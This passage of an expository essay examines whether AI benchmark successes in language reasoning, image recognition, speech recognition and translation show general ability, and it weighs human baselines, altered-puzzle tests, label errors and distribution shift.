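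She also finds it in the names of benchmarks. By 2021 machines had passed the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and news outlets ran headlines saying that AI had overtaken people at understanding language. But such human scores typically came from paid online workers. Many of these tests also let machines find the right answer from patterns in the data, without the skill being tested.

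Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no fixed collection of items can stand for an open-ended ability such as seeing or understanding language. A high score on ImageNet, for example, shows that a system can apply ImageNet's labels to similar photographs. Concluding that the system can see requires a separate reason to think that those photographs represent what seeing involves.

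School exams have the same weakness, but they remain useful because people's abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve the equations on a test can usually solve others. Nobody can assume this of a machine, so the dispute over benchmarks is largely about whether a model's abilities go together in the same way.

The fourth fallacy Mitchell describes is that intelligence is all in the brain. One of her examples is an estimate that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to do tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. She cites research suggesting that people's concepts, even abstract ones, depend on having a body that perceives and acts. This argument is weaker for desk work now that models without bodies write programs and contribute to mathematical research. It may still hold for physical work.

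### Going beyond the examples

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, explained why success on a test might not carry over. He argued that deep networks interpolate well, given enough data, but extrapolate badly. Interpolation means answering between known examples, and extrapolation means going beyond them. If a program has learned prices from houses of 50 to 150 square metres, pricing a house of 100 square metres is interpolation and pricing a castle is extrapolation.

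One of Marcus's examples is the video game Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A widely shared video credited DeepMind's program with realising that the best method was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested a successor to that program on slightly changed versions of the game. It failed when they changed the paddle's height or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that these programs had no concept of a wall or a paddle, and had only learned what to do in familiar arrangements.

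He gives a similar case for language. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested 16 systems that answered questions by picking out words from a passage. One system had correctly identified the quarterback John Elway in a passage about the American football final. Jia and Liang then added an irrelevant sentence about a different player in an invented competition. Such additions cut average accuracy across the systems from 75 to 36 per cent.

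Marcus also thought deep learning lacked any way to learn from a definition. He invented the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 and under 21. People who hear the definition can say at once whether they have any schmisters, while a network of the time would have needed many labelled examples.

Some of Marcus's argument is out of date. A chatbot given the definition of a schmister can now answer questions about a family. Marcus also wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and performance has improved greatly since then. This may be because networks have become better at extrapolating, or because their training data has grown until few ordinary questions lie outside it. Loss would fall in either case, so a falling loss cannot show which explanation is right. If the second is right, models will be useful for most purposes but still fail on problems that are really new.

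### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

François Chollet, then at Google, proposed a way to tell these explanations apart in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separated skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring skill. Developers can buy skill at almost any fixed task with enough examples or enough built-in knowledge, so a high score partly reflects what they spent. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and experience into skill, over a range of tasks. A simplified version of his formula is

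intelligence = average over tasks of (S × G) / (P + E)

S is the skill the system reaches. G is the generalisation difficulty, or how much of the test the training does not already cover. P is the relevant knowledge the system started with (its priors), and E is the relevant experience it then received. The full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over different courses of training.

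Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge. One needs 9 units of experience and the other needs 899. The first scores 0.45 / 10 = 0.045 and the second scores 0.45 / 900 = 0.0005, which is 90 times lower, although an ordinary benchmark would rank them as equal. If the training already covers everything in the test, the generalisation difficulty is 0, and the task adds nothing to the measure however well the system performs.

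Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because Chollet defines the quantities by the length of the shortest program that solves a problem, and there is no general way to find that program. He built a set of visual puzzles, ARC, as a practical substitute.

One objection is that users care about skill, so a patient with a correct diagnosis has no reason to mind how many examples the program needed. But efficiency helps predict what a method can learn next, because one that needs millions of examples will stall on work that offers a few dozen. General-purpose models are harder to judge. Chollet's measure counts their pre-training heavily against them, but they look like very quick learners to a user who adds a new task with a few lines of instructions.

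### The altered Monty Hall puzzles

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game show has a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the others. The player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers door 2 instead. The player should switch. Door 1 had a one-in-three chance of hiding the car, and the host can always find a goat to show, so that chance has not changed. Door 2 now has the remaining two-thirds.

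Haigh gave ChatGPT the standard text of the Monty Hall problem and received a concise, correct explanation. He then changed a word or two to produce six versions in which switching doors does not help.

| Haigh's change | Right answer |
|---|---|
| The host offers door 3, which is open and shows a goat | Stay, because door 3 certainly loses |
| Door 3 turns out to hide the car | It makes no difference, since goats are behind both closed doors |
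| All three doors hide goats | It makes no difference |
| One door hides a goat and two hide cars | It makes no difference, since cars are behind both closed doors |
| The player wants a goat | Stay, because door 1 hides a goat two times in three |
| There are only two doors, and the host opens door 2 to show the goat | Stay, because door 1 certainly hides the car |

ChatGPT recommended switching doors every time, even in the two-door version of the Monty Hall problem, where switching meant giving up a guaranteed car for a goat. Haigh concluded that it was "just faking it" and that its apparent reasoning reflected how often the classic puzzle appears in its training data.

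Haigh's column, written in 2024 and published in February 2025, covers six puzzles and one chatbot. He does not give the chatbot's version or say how often he repeated each question. But other researchers found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) lightly edited 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. Leading models did well on the difficult originals but poorly on the easy versions. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the best of 11 models were nearly perfect on familiar puzzles and much worse on altered ones. Asking the models to reason in steps helped but did not close the gap.

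### How the models of 2026 do

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports tests of models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 textbook probability problems and 0.59 on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning scored highest on the misleading problems, at 0.84.

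One of the 20 is a reversed Monty Hall puzzle. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, but the player wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire. The host cannot tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other two doors at random from those that hide a sheep, and the player sees that it is the ordinary one. In *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), the same three mathematicians show that the player should stay. The player's first choice is equally likely to be any of three things:

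- The billionaire's sheep (probability 1/3). The host must then open the door with the ordinary sheep.
- The car (1/3). The host opens the door with the ordinary sheep half the time, which contributes 1/6.
- The ordinary sheep (1/3). The host would have had to show the billionaire's sheep, and he did not.

The ordinary sheep therefore appears with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and staying wins with probability (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. Several models from the first half of 2026 gave the classic puzzle's answer, which is to switch. They still made Haigh's kind of error, though on a harder question than his.

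The gap between 0.96 and 0.59 probably overstates the weakness. Some of the 20 problems need much longer calculations than a textbook exercise, and at least one has two reasonable answers. In that problem, a thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of them is a petunia. If Bob saw one particular plant, the chance that both are petunias is 50/100, or one half, which is the official answer. If he knows only that at least one is a petunia, the chance is 1,275/3,825, or one third. A model that used the second interpretation would lose the mark despite sound reasoning.

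Comparing classic paradoxes with disguised versions of them gives better evidence, because the underlying structure stays the same. Accuracy was on average more than 20 per cent lower on the disguised versions. Adding a wrong answer with a plausible justification that another model had written also reduced accuracy by 34 per cent, and every model was affected.

Ambiguous questions have also weakened a well-known earlier result. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) rewrote school arithmetic problems with new names and numbers, and in one version added a sentence that was meant to be irrelevant. Accuracy fell sharply, which they took as a sign of pattern matching. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test in March 2026 with new sentences and at first found a similar drop. But many of those sentences could reasonably have changed the answer, such as one that gave the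 item's sale price from last month. When the testers kept only sentences that were clearly irrelevant, the drop was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for GPT-4o, a model from the original study. The retest doesn't disprove the original result, because only 117 of 945 questions were left after this filtering and the original sentences were never available for comparison.

Results also vary widely between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) presented problems from a mathematics contest in 13 distorted formats. GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent, but Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52 per cent. The accuracy of some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fell to zero on certain distortions. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, found that models trained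 to reason were clearly better than earlier ones, but their performance still fluctuated strongly between equally difficult versions of a simple problem. Since some models barely react to changes of format, sensitivity to format cannot be inherent in deep learning.

Newer models have closed the gap with ordinary people on at least one test designed to expose models' weaknesses. SimpleBench has more than 200 trick questions and a human baseline of 83.7 per cent. Claude Fable scored 81.9 per cent. According to Tabbit, which tracks such results, Fable 5.1 later scored 86.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5 per cent. The baseline comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each, so a three-point lead means little.

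Human baselines can be wrong in other ways. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examined a claim that language models understand simple statements less well than people do. It found that the earlier comparison overestimated people's comprehension and underestimated the models'. People and the weaker models also had trouble with the same kinds of question.

### The AI effect and the sceptics' later positions

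Supporters of the break view often reply that sceptics raise the standard for intelligence after every success. This is the AI effect, in which people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Haigh quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version: "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

Changing the test for general intelligence after a machine passes it is sometimes justified. Many people expected that a machine would need general intelligence to beat a chess champion. Deep Blue beat one but could do nothing except play chess, so it was sensible to conclude that chess had been a poor test. Changing the test is harder to defend when a single model passes one test after another, because each time it becomes less likely that the new test was also a poor one. Sceptics can avoid the accusation that they keep changing the test by naming one in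 advance and accepting the result.

Sceptical claims have become weaker. In 2018 Marcus listed things that deep learning could not do. In 2026 Avena and colleagues accepted that some models solve most of the problems in their paper, but objected that this ability is not yet stable when the wording changes. Such unreliability matters to anyone who depends on the answers, but it supports much less of the original sceptical view.

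Others have moved to claims that are harder to test. A University of Sydney article (2026) compares developers who tune models for leaderboards to students cramming for an exam. It quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American AI association, who says the essence of humanity is the ability to "tackle previously unimaginable questions". The cramming comparison is fair, and testers can check it with fresh questions. But nobody can write an exam of unimaginable questions, so no result could count against Kambhampati's criterion.

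The two views can overlap. Yann LeCun helped make the early case for deep learning, but Haigh quotes him as saying that large language models are "not a path toward human-level intelligence". Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long been dismissive of such programs, but said in 2023 that their progress had shaken his beliefs about the mind. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research. Changes of mind like these show that the progress surprised informed people, but they are weaker evidence than the systems' performance.

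### What would count against the narrow-task view

The view combines two claims. The first is that AI has solved only specified tasks. This would be false if systems regularly succeeded at work without a fixed output or scoring rule, as judged afterwards by the people who needed it done. The second is that success at specified tasks is not progress towards general ability. This would be harder to defend if skill carried over between tasks, so that one general-purpose model learned new ones from a few examples or a page of instructions.

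Predicting protein structures and forecasting weather come close to having all four parts of a specified task, so even complete success at them is compatible with the view that only such tasks have been solved. Image and speech recognition provide better evidence when the photographs and recordings come from outside the test set. If accuracy on the same material falls much further for machines than for people, that supports the view, and if it falls about equally for both, that counts against it. Robots that work in unfamiliar homes would be stronger evidence against the view, because the four parts are hardest to find in a home.

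## How far image recognition has come

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which AlexNet won in 2012, began in 2010 and became the standard measure of progress in image recognition. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers picked 1,000 categories, such as "cowboy boot" and "water snake". Teams trained programs on more than a million labelled photographs, then ran them on 100,000 new photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret.

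Top-5 error, the contest's main score, is the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses matches the label. The contest allows five guesses because a photograph of a desk may show a mouse, a keyboard and a telephone, while its label names only one of them. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that in tests on the 2010 data, AlexNet's first guess was wrong 39.7 per cent of the time, and all five guesses were wrong 18.9 per cent of the time.

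| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8 |
| 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57 |

AlexNet's often-quoted error rate of 15.3 per cent comes from a version trained on extra pictures. The runner-up in 2012, which used older methods, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. A year later almost every team had switched to deep convolutional networks.

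ResNet made it possible to train much deeper networks. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that adding layers to an ordinary network could make it worse. An 18-layer network's first guess was wrong on 27.9 per cent of photographs, and a 34-layer network's on 28.5 per cent. The deeper network also did worse on its own training examples, although it could have matched the shallower one if its extra layers had passed their input on unchanged. Gradient descent did not find that setting. ResNet makes it easy to find by adding the input of each block of layers, x, to the block's computed result, F(x). The block then outputs F(x) + x, so it passes its input on unchanged if its weights bring F(x) to zero. This change cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.0 per cent, and the team went on to train networks of 152 layers.

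### Where the human figure comes from

People often compare these scores with a human error of 5.1 per cent, which comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had an annotator practise on 500 images and then label 1,500 test images, choosing five of 1,000 categories for each and taking about a minute per image. GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 6.8 per cent. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, had an error of 12.0 per cent on 258 images.

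In February 2015 Microsoft's *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94 per cent, the first published score below the human figure. But the human figure came from one well-practised person labelling 1,500 images, so sampling error alone is about 1.1 percentage points either way, and the result was a tie. ResNet's 3.57 per cent, later that year, clearly beat the same person. Microsoft's researchers warned in the February paper that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general.

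The annotator and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes, and these differences are more informative than the error totals. About 37 per cent of the annotator's errors came from confusing similar species or breeds (the list has some 120 kinds of dog), and another 24 per cent from not realising that the right category was on the list. Practice would reduce both. GoogLeNet was good at dog breeds, but about a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, and 13 per cent involved photographs with colour filters. The annotator made no errors for either reason. The contest therefore gave machines a good deal of credit for expertise that few people have or need.

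### New photographs, odd angles and misleading textures

By 2019, researchers had been comparing their programs on the same ImageNet pictures for most of a decade, so they might have been choosing designs that happened to suit those pictures. To check this, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested a wide range of existing models on them. The models' first-guess accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original pictures.

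Yet the models that did best on the old photographs also did best on the new ones, and each gain on the old set came with a larger gain on the new. This suggests that the progress did not come from fitting the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that the models could not handle even this small change. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues (2020) trained five people to label both sets and found that they were equally accurate on the two, while every model was less accurate on the new one.

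ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, is a harder test. Photographers tend to show a chair upright and in a room, and a program can rely on such habits to recognise it. For ObjectNet, paid volunteers photographed household objects in their own homes, with randomly assigned rotations, backgrounds and camera angles, so a chair might lie on its back on a bed. ObjectNet has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. Models that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet, although the objects were mostly centred and in full view.

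Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) found one reason for such failures. They made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, while ResNet-50, a common version of ResNet, chose it 22 per cent of the time. Texture is usually enough to classify an ImageNet photograph, so the network could do well in training without learning much about shape. The same network chose the shape about 81 per cent of the time after training on ImageNet pictures repainted in various artists' styles, which made texture useless as a clue, so the bias was not built into the network's design.

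In 2019, the evidence favoured the view that machines had learned only a narrow task. They had matched a person on one collection of photographs, but their accuracy fell much further than people's on different photographs.

### Training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match, so it needs no labelled ImageNet examples. Alec Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with a ResNet that had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

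| Test set | ResNet-101 (% correct) | CLIP (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| New photographs (Recht and colleagues) | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Sketches of ImageNet categories | 25.2 | 60.2 |

The drop in accuracy on ObjectNet shrank from 44 points to 4, and the drop on freshly collected photographs halved. This is strong evidence against the claim that deep learning can only handle pictures like those in its benchmark. As with language models, the programs may extrapolate better, or their training data may now include pictures like those in the test, since 400 million pictures from the internet include plenty of sketches and overturned chairs. Under either explanation, the programs are more useful for tasks such as recognising a chair on a bed.

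Geirhos and colleagues returned to the comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people who saw blurred, noisy or otherwise altered pictures for a fraction of a second. The best models were now more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets of pictures. Their mistakes still differed from people's, though training on more data often narrowed the difference.

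Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouping the pictures by how hard people found them. Models usually beat people on clear pictures, while people often did better on heavily blurred ones. Models trained on both images and text made the most human-like errors, but no model's errors matched people's as closely as people's matched each other's. A user who sees a model do well on familiar pictures therefore cannot safely guess where it will go wrong.

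### How many of the labels are wrong

Labelling errors limit what any of these scores can measure. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images, the public set on which most researchers report their results. Seven trained annotators worked through related categories together, with suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, and another labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows an American sidewinder. A third of the images show objects from more than one category, and 3.8 per cent show nothing from any category.

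Of the 48,114 images with a valid category, 4,150 have a wrong label. A program that never repeated a wrong label could therefore score at most 91.4 per cent against the original labels. EVA-02, a leading classifier trained for ImageNet, scores 91.3 per cent, but the study's figures imply that it repeated the wrong label on at least 1,370 of those 4,150 images, about as often as it gave a correct one. With 1,000 categories to choose from, this cannot be coincidence, so EVA-02 has evidently learned some of the labellers' habits as well as the objects.

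EVA-02's first guess was correct about 97 per cent of the time when the original label was right. General-purpose models gained more from the corrections. GPT-5.4, for example, rose from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent, still well below EVA-02. But GPT-5.4 lost only about 2 points on drawings, toys and other stylised versions of objects, while EfficientNetV2, another classifier trained on ImageNet labels, lost almost 10. EVA-02 relied heavily on surroundings. Its accuracy fell by 33 points when the testers cropped pictures tightly around each object, although some of these objects were very small.

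Wrong labels also affect the newer test sets. Volkov and colleagues looked at pictures for which two very different models gave the same answer and the label was different. From these they estimate at least 436 additional wrong labels in the set by Recht and colleagues (about 4 per cent), and the same number among the 18,574 ObjectNet pictures they checked (about 2 per cent). They assume that two models are no more likely to share a mistake on harder pictures, which is doubtful. Even if the estimate is right, wrong labels could explain perhaps a third of the drop that Recht and colleagues measured and very little of the drop on ObjectNet.

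### Puzzles that small children can solve

The dispute has since moved from naming objects to other visual skills. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) presents 388 picture puzzles based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. The puzzles require almost no knowledge or reading. In one, the test-taker follows tangled lines to find which bin each piece of rubbish reaches, and in another they count the blocks in a pile when some are hidden. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1 per cent, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent.

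| Type of puzzle | Adults (%) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting blocks in a pile | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Mazes | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Finding the identical figure | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| Working out the rule in a pattern | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| All 388 puzzles | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn the picture into words and then reason about the words. Words can't describe the exact curve of a line well, so a model tracing one line often switches to another where they cross. This fits the table, in which the models do best on patterns that follow a rule one can state. Having to put the answer into words does not seem to be the only problem, because the best image generator the team tested, which draws its answers, solved 18.3 per cent of an adapted set and none of the mazes.

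The paper's most quoted finding is that most leading models scored below three-year-olds. It comes from 20 of the 388 puzzles, which 20 children in each of four age groups attempted at one school. Only Gemini consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. Each puzzle is worth 5 points, so the ranking by age is rough. The gap between models and adults was measured on all 388 puzzles and is much more reliable.

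The gap has also been closing quickly. In June LLM Stats' *BabyVision* page listed Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 68.5 per cent. By July another leaderboard listed Muse Spark 1.1 at 76.3 per cent. Measured against the same adults, the gap had shrunk from 44 points to 18 in about six months, and it is probably smaller now that stronger models have come out. These later scores did not come from Chen and colleagues' own tests, so the conditions may differ. Developers can also train models on the same kinds of puzzles. Testing the models on a new set with unfamiliar kinds would show how much of the gain is general.

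### Whether classifiers draw boundaries where people do

Two systems can classify every ordinary photograph the same way and still draw the boundaries between categories in different places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They tested four classifiers trained to give the same answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers had hoped that this training would also make classifiers categorize images more as people do.

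Researchers used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that one classifier confidently put in one category, such as lion, and a second classifier put in another, such as race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories. Each classifier matched their choices about half the time (48.6 to 51.3 per cent), while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

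The four results were bound to average 50 per cent, because whenever a person sided with one classifier, the other had to be wrong. Figures near 50 per cent are therefore weaker evidence against the classifiers than they appear. They do show that none of the four was closer to people than the others, since a classifier with human-like boundaries would have scored about 86 per cent. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The study covered only classifiers trained to resist tampering, and image-and-text models might do better.

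### Which part of seeing is solved

Naming the main object in a clear photograph, from a preset list of categories, is solved. This task is fully specified, so success at it alone is compatible with the narrow-task view. The results on ObjectNet and sketches favour the break view, because the same general method, trained on many more pictures, recovered most of the accuracy lost on odd angles and drawings without anyone having to design a program for them.

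By the middle of 2026, AI models still could not reliably follow a line through a tangle or work out the shape of a pile of blocks. These failures support the narrow-task view's claim that success at one visual task is little evidence of success at another, even one that a small child finds easier. They are weaker support for its claim that such successes lead nowhere, since general-purpose models closed more than half of the gap on these puzzles within months. Recognition also remains unreliable, and a model's mistakes are often ones that a person would not have made or expected, which matters for uses such as a driverless car's cameras.

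## Speech recognition and translation outside the test set

A system reaches human parity when it scores as well as people on the same test. Microsoft announced parity for speech recognition in 2016 and for translating Chinese news into English in 2018. The systems did get those scores, but other researchers questioned how carefully the people in the comparison had worked and how closely the test material resembled ordinary speech and writing.

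### Word error rate

Speech researchers usually report a word error rate. Someone first writes down exactly what the speaker said. A program then finds the smallest number of changes that would turn this reference into the recogniser's output, counting substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). If the reference has N words,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says 100 words, and the recogniser gets three wrong, leaves one out and adds one that nobody said. The word error rate is (3 + 1 + 1) / 100, or 5 per cent. Every word has equal weight, so leaving out "not" raises the rate by the same amount as leaving out "the".

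For decades the main test of conversational speech recognition was Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which American strangers discuss a set topic. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives the results up to that year, though the test recordings changed during that time.

| Year | System | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A leading recogniser of the time | 43 |
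| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3 |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2 |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0 |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8 |

### Two measurements of human error

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared Microsoft's system with professional transcribers on Switchboard and on CallHome, which consists of calls between friends and relatives. The system did very slightly better on both. IBM then tested human transcribers itself and found that they made fewer errors than Microsoft had measured.

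| | Switchboard (%) | CallHome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, measured by Microsoft | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| People, measured by IBM | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's system | 5.5 | 10.3 |

The two companies tested their transcribers differently. According to *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021), Microsoft used a transcription service it already ran recordings through every week, in which one person typed the transcript and a second corrected it. IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment, and IBM reported the result of the most accurate one.

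On Microsoft's figures, the error rate was about 5 points higher on CallHome's calls between friends and relatives than on Switchboard's calls between strangers, for both people and the machine. On IBM's figures, it was 1.7 points higher for people and 4.8 for the machine, which suggests that the machine depended much more on familiar conditions than people did. IBM's paper, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". It noted that nearly all the available training recordings resembled Switchboard, so CallHome was a case of distribution shift.

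Human error rates vary with how carefully people transcribe, so neither company's figure is the one true human rate. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a study in which very careful transcribers made 4.1 to 4.5 per cent errors and quick ones 9.6 per cent on the same material. Microsoft's follow-up paper, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), called human error "a moving target". The 2016 system is most fairly described as having matched a commercial transcription service on telephone calls. In August 2017 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1 per cent on Switchboard, equal to IBM's stricter human figure for that test.

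### Accents, noise and several speakers

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested the speech recognisers of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35 per cent for the Black speakers and 19 per cent for the white speakers. To check whether vocabulary explained the gap, they compared identical short phrases spoken by both groups. The systems still made about twice as many errors on the Black speakers' recordings, so the gap came mainly from how the systems handled pronunciation and rhythm. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues found that such failures made African American users feel "othered".

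Even for white speakers, the error rate of 19 per cent was more than three times Microsoft's Switchboard figure, so a recogniser could match human transcribers on one collection of recordings and still get about a fifth of the words wrong on another.

Much broader training data recovered a good part of the lost accuracy, as it had with photographs. OpenAI trained Whisper (2022) on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings from the internet. Its error rate on clear readings of audiobooks was 2.7 per cent, the same as that of an older network trained only on audiobooks. On a range of other recordings, Whisper averaged 12.8 per cent, compared with 29.3 per cent for the older network. On a collection of African American speech that Koenecke and colleagues had also drawn on, Whisper's rate was about 16 per cent, compared with about 36 per cent for the older network.

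By 2025 the gap in accuracy between kinds of English recording had narrowed but was still noticeable. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, released that July, had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on clear audiobook readings and 10.2 per cent on business meetings in which each speaker wore a microphone. When testers added noise as loud as the voice to the audiobooks, the rate rose to about 10 per cent.

Newer recognisers also sometimes invent text. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. An invented sentence barely changes the word error rate over a long recording, but it could be serious in a patient's notes.

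The number of languages covered has grown much faster than accuracy. Meta's Omnilingual ASR (November 2025) transcribes more than 1,600 languages. Its character error rate, which is word error rate calculated on letters, is below 10 per cent for 78 per cent of them, but for only 36 per cent of the languages with the least training data. Products cover far fewer languages. Stasimioti (2026) reports in *Meta Latest Lab With Real-Time Multilingual Transcription* that Meta trained its September 2026 model for live captions and group conversations on just over 70.

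### From phrase tables to neural translation

Until about 2016 most online translation was phrase-based. A program collected short runs of words and their usual translations from millions of translated sentences, and gave each translation a probability. To translate a new sentence into English, it split the sentence into these runs and searched for the combination of translations with the highest score. The score combined the translations' probabilities with an estimate of how likely the English words were to follow one another, based on counts of short word sequences.

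Counting short runs of words works badly when the clue to a word's meaning is far from it. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". In "L'avocat que ma sœur m'a donné hier est mûr" (the avocado that my sister gave me yesterday is ripe), only the last word rules out the lawyer. In the English version, "ripe" comes eight words after "avocado", so no run of five words contains both.

A neural translator processes the whole sentence before it generates any of the translation. One part of the network represents each source word based on the words around it, so *mûr* can make the fruit meaning of *avocat* more likely. Another part generates the translation one word at a time, using the source sentence and the words already generated to calculate a probability for every possible next word. Google's first version used recurrent networks, and later systems use the transformer.

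Google switched from a phrase-based to a neural translation system in 2016 and reported that the new system cut translation errors by 60 per cent on average. This meant that it closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the old system and human translators in ratings of isolated, simple sentences. For Chinese to English, raters gave the phrase-based system 3.69 on a scale from 0 to 6, the neural system 4.26 and human translators 4.64.

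### The parity result for Chinese news

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system matched professional translators on a standard set of about 2,000 sentences from Chinese news. Bilingual crowd workers rated the English translations one sentence at a time, and their ratings of the system and the professionals showed no statistically significant difference.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators as judges. The judges saw a human translation and a machine translation without knowing which was which. Some judged single sentences and others whole articles.

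| What the judges compared | Preferred the human (%) | Preferred the machine (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single sentences | 41 | 50 |
| Accuracy of whole articles | 52 | 37 |
| Fluency of single sentences | 51 | 32 |
| Fluency of whole articles | 50 | 22 |

The machine's lead in accuracy on single sentences was too small to be significant, so parity held on that measure, but parity disappeared when the judges could see the whole article. In one case the system gave the same phone service a different name each time, though each name looked acceptable by itself. The fluency result for single sentences suggests that professionals also noticed awkward English that the crowd workers had accepted.

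Antonio Toral and colleagues found a further problem in the same year. Half of the "Chinese" sentences came from English articles translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep the structure of the original, which makes it easier to translate back into English. The human translations were better than the machine's on the sentences that Chinese journalists had written. Toral and colleagues also found that professional judges agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and separated human from machine work more clearly.

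### The WMT results of 2025

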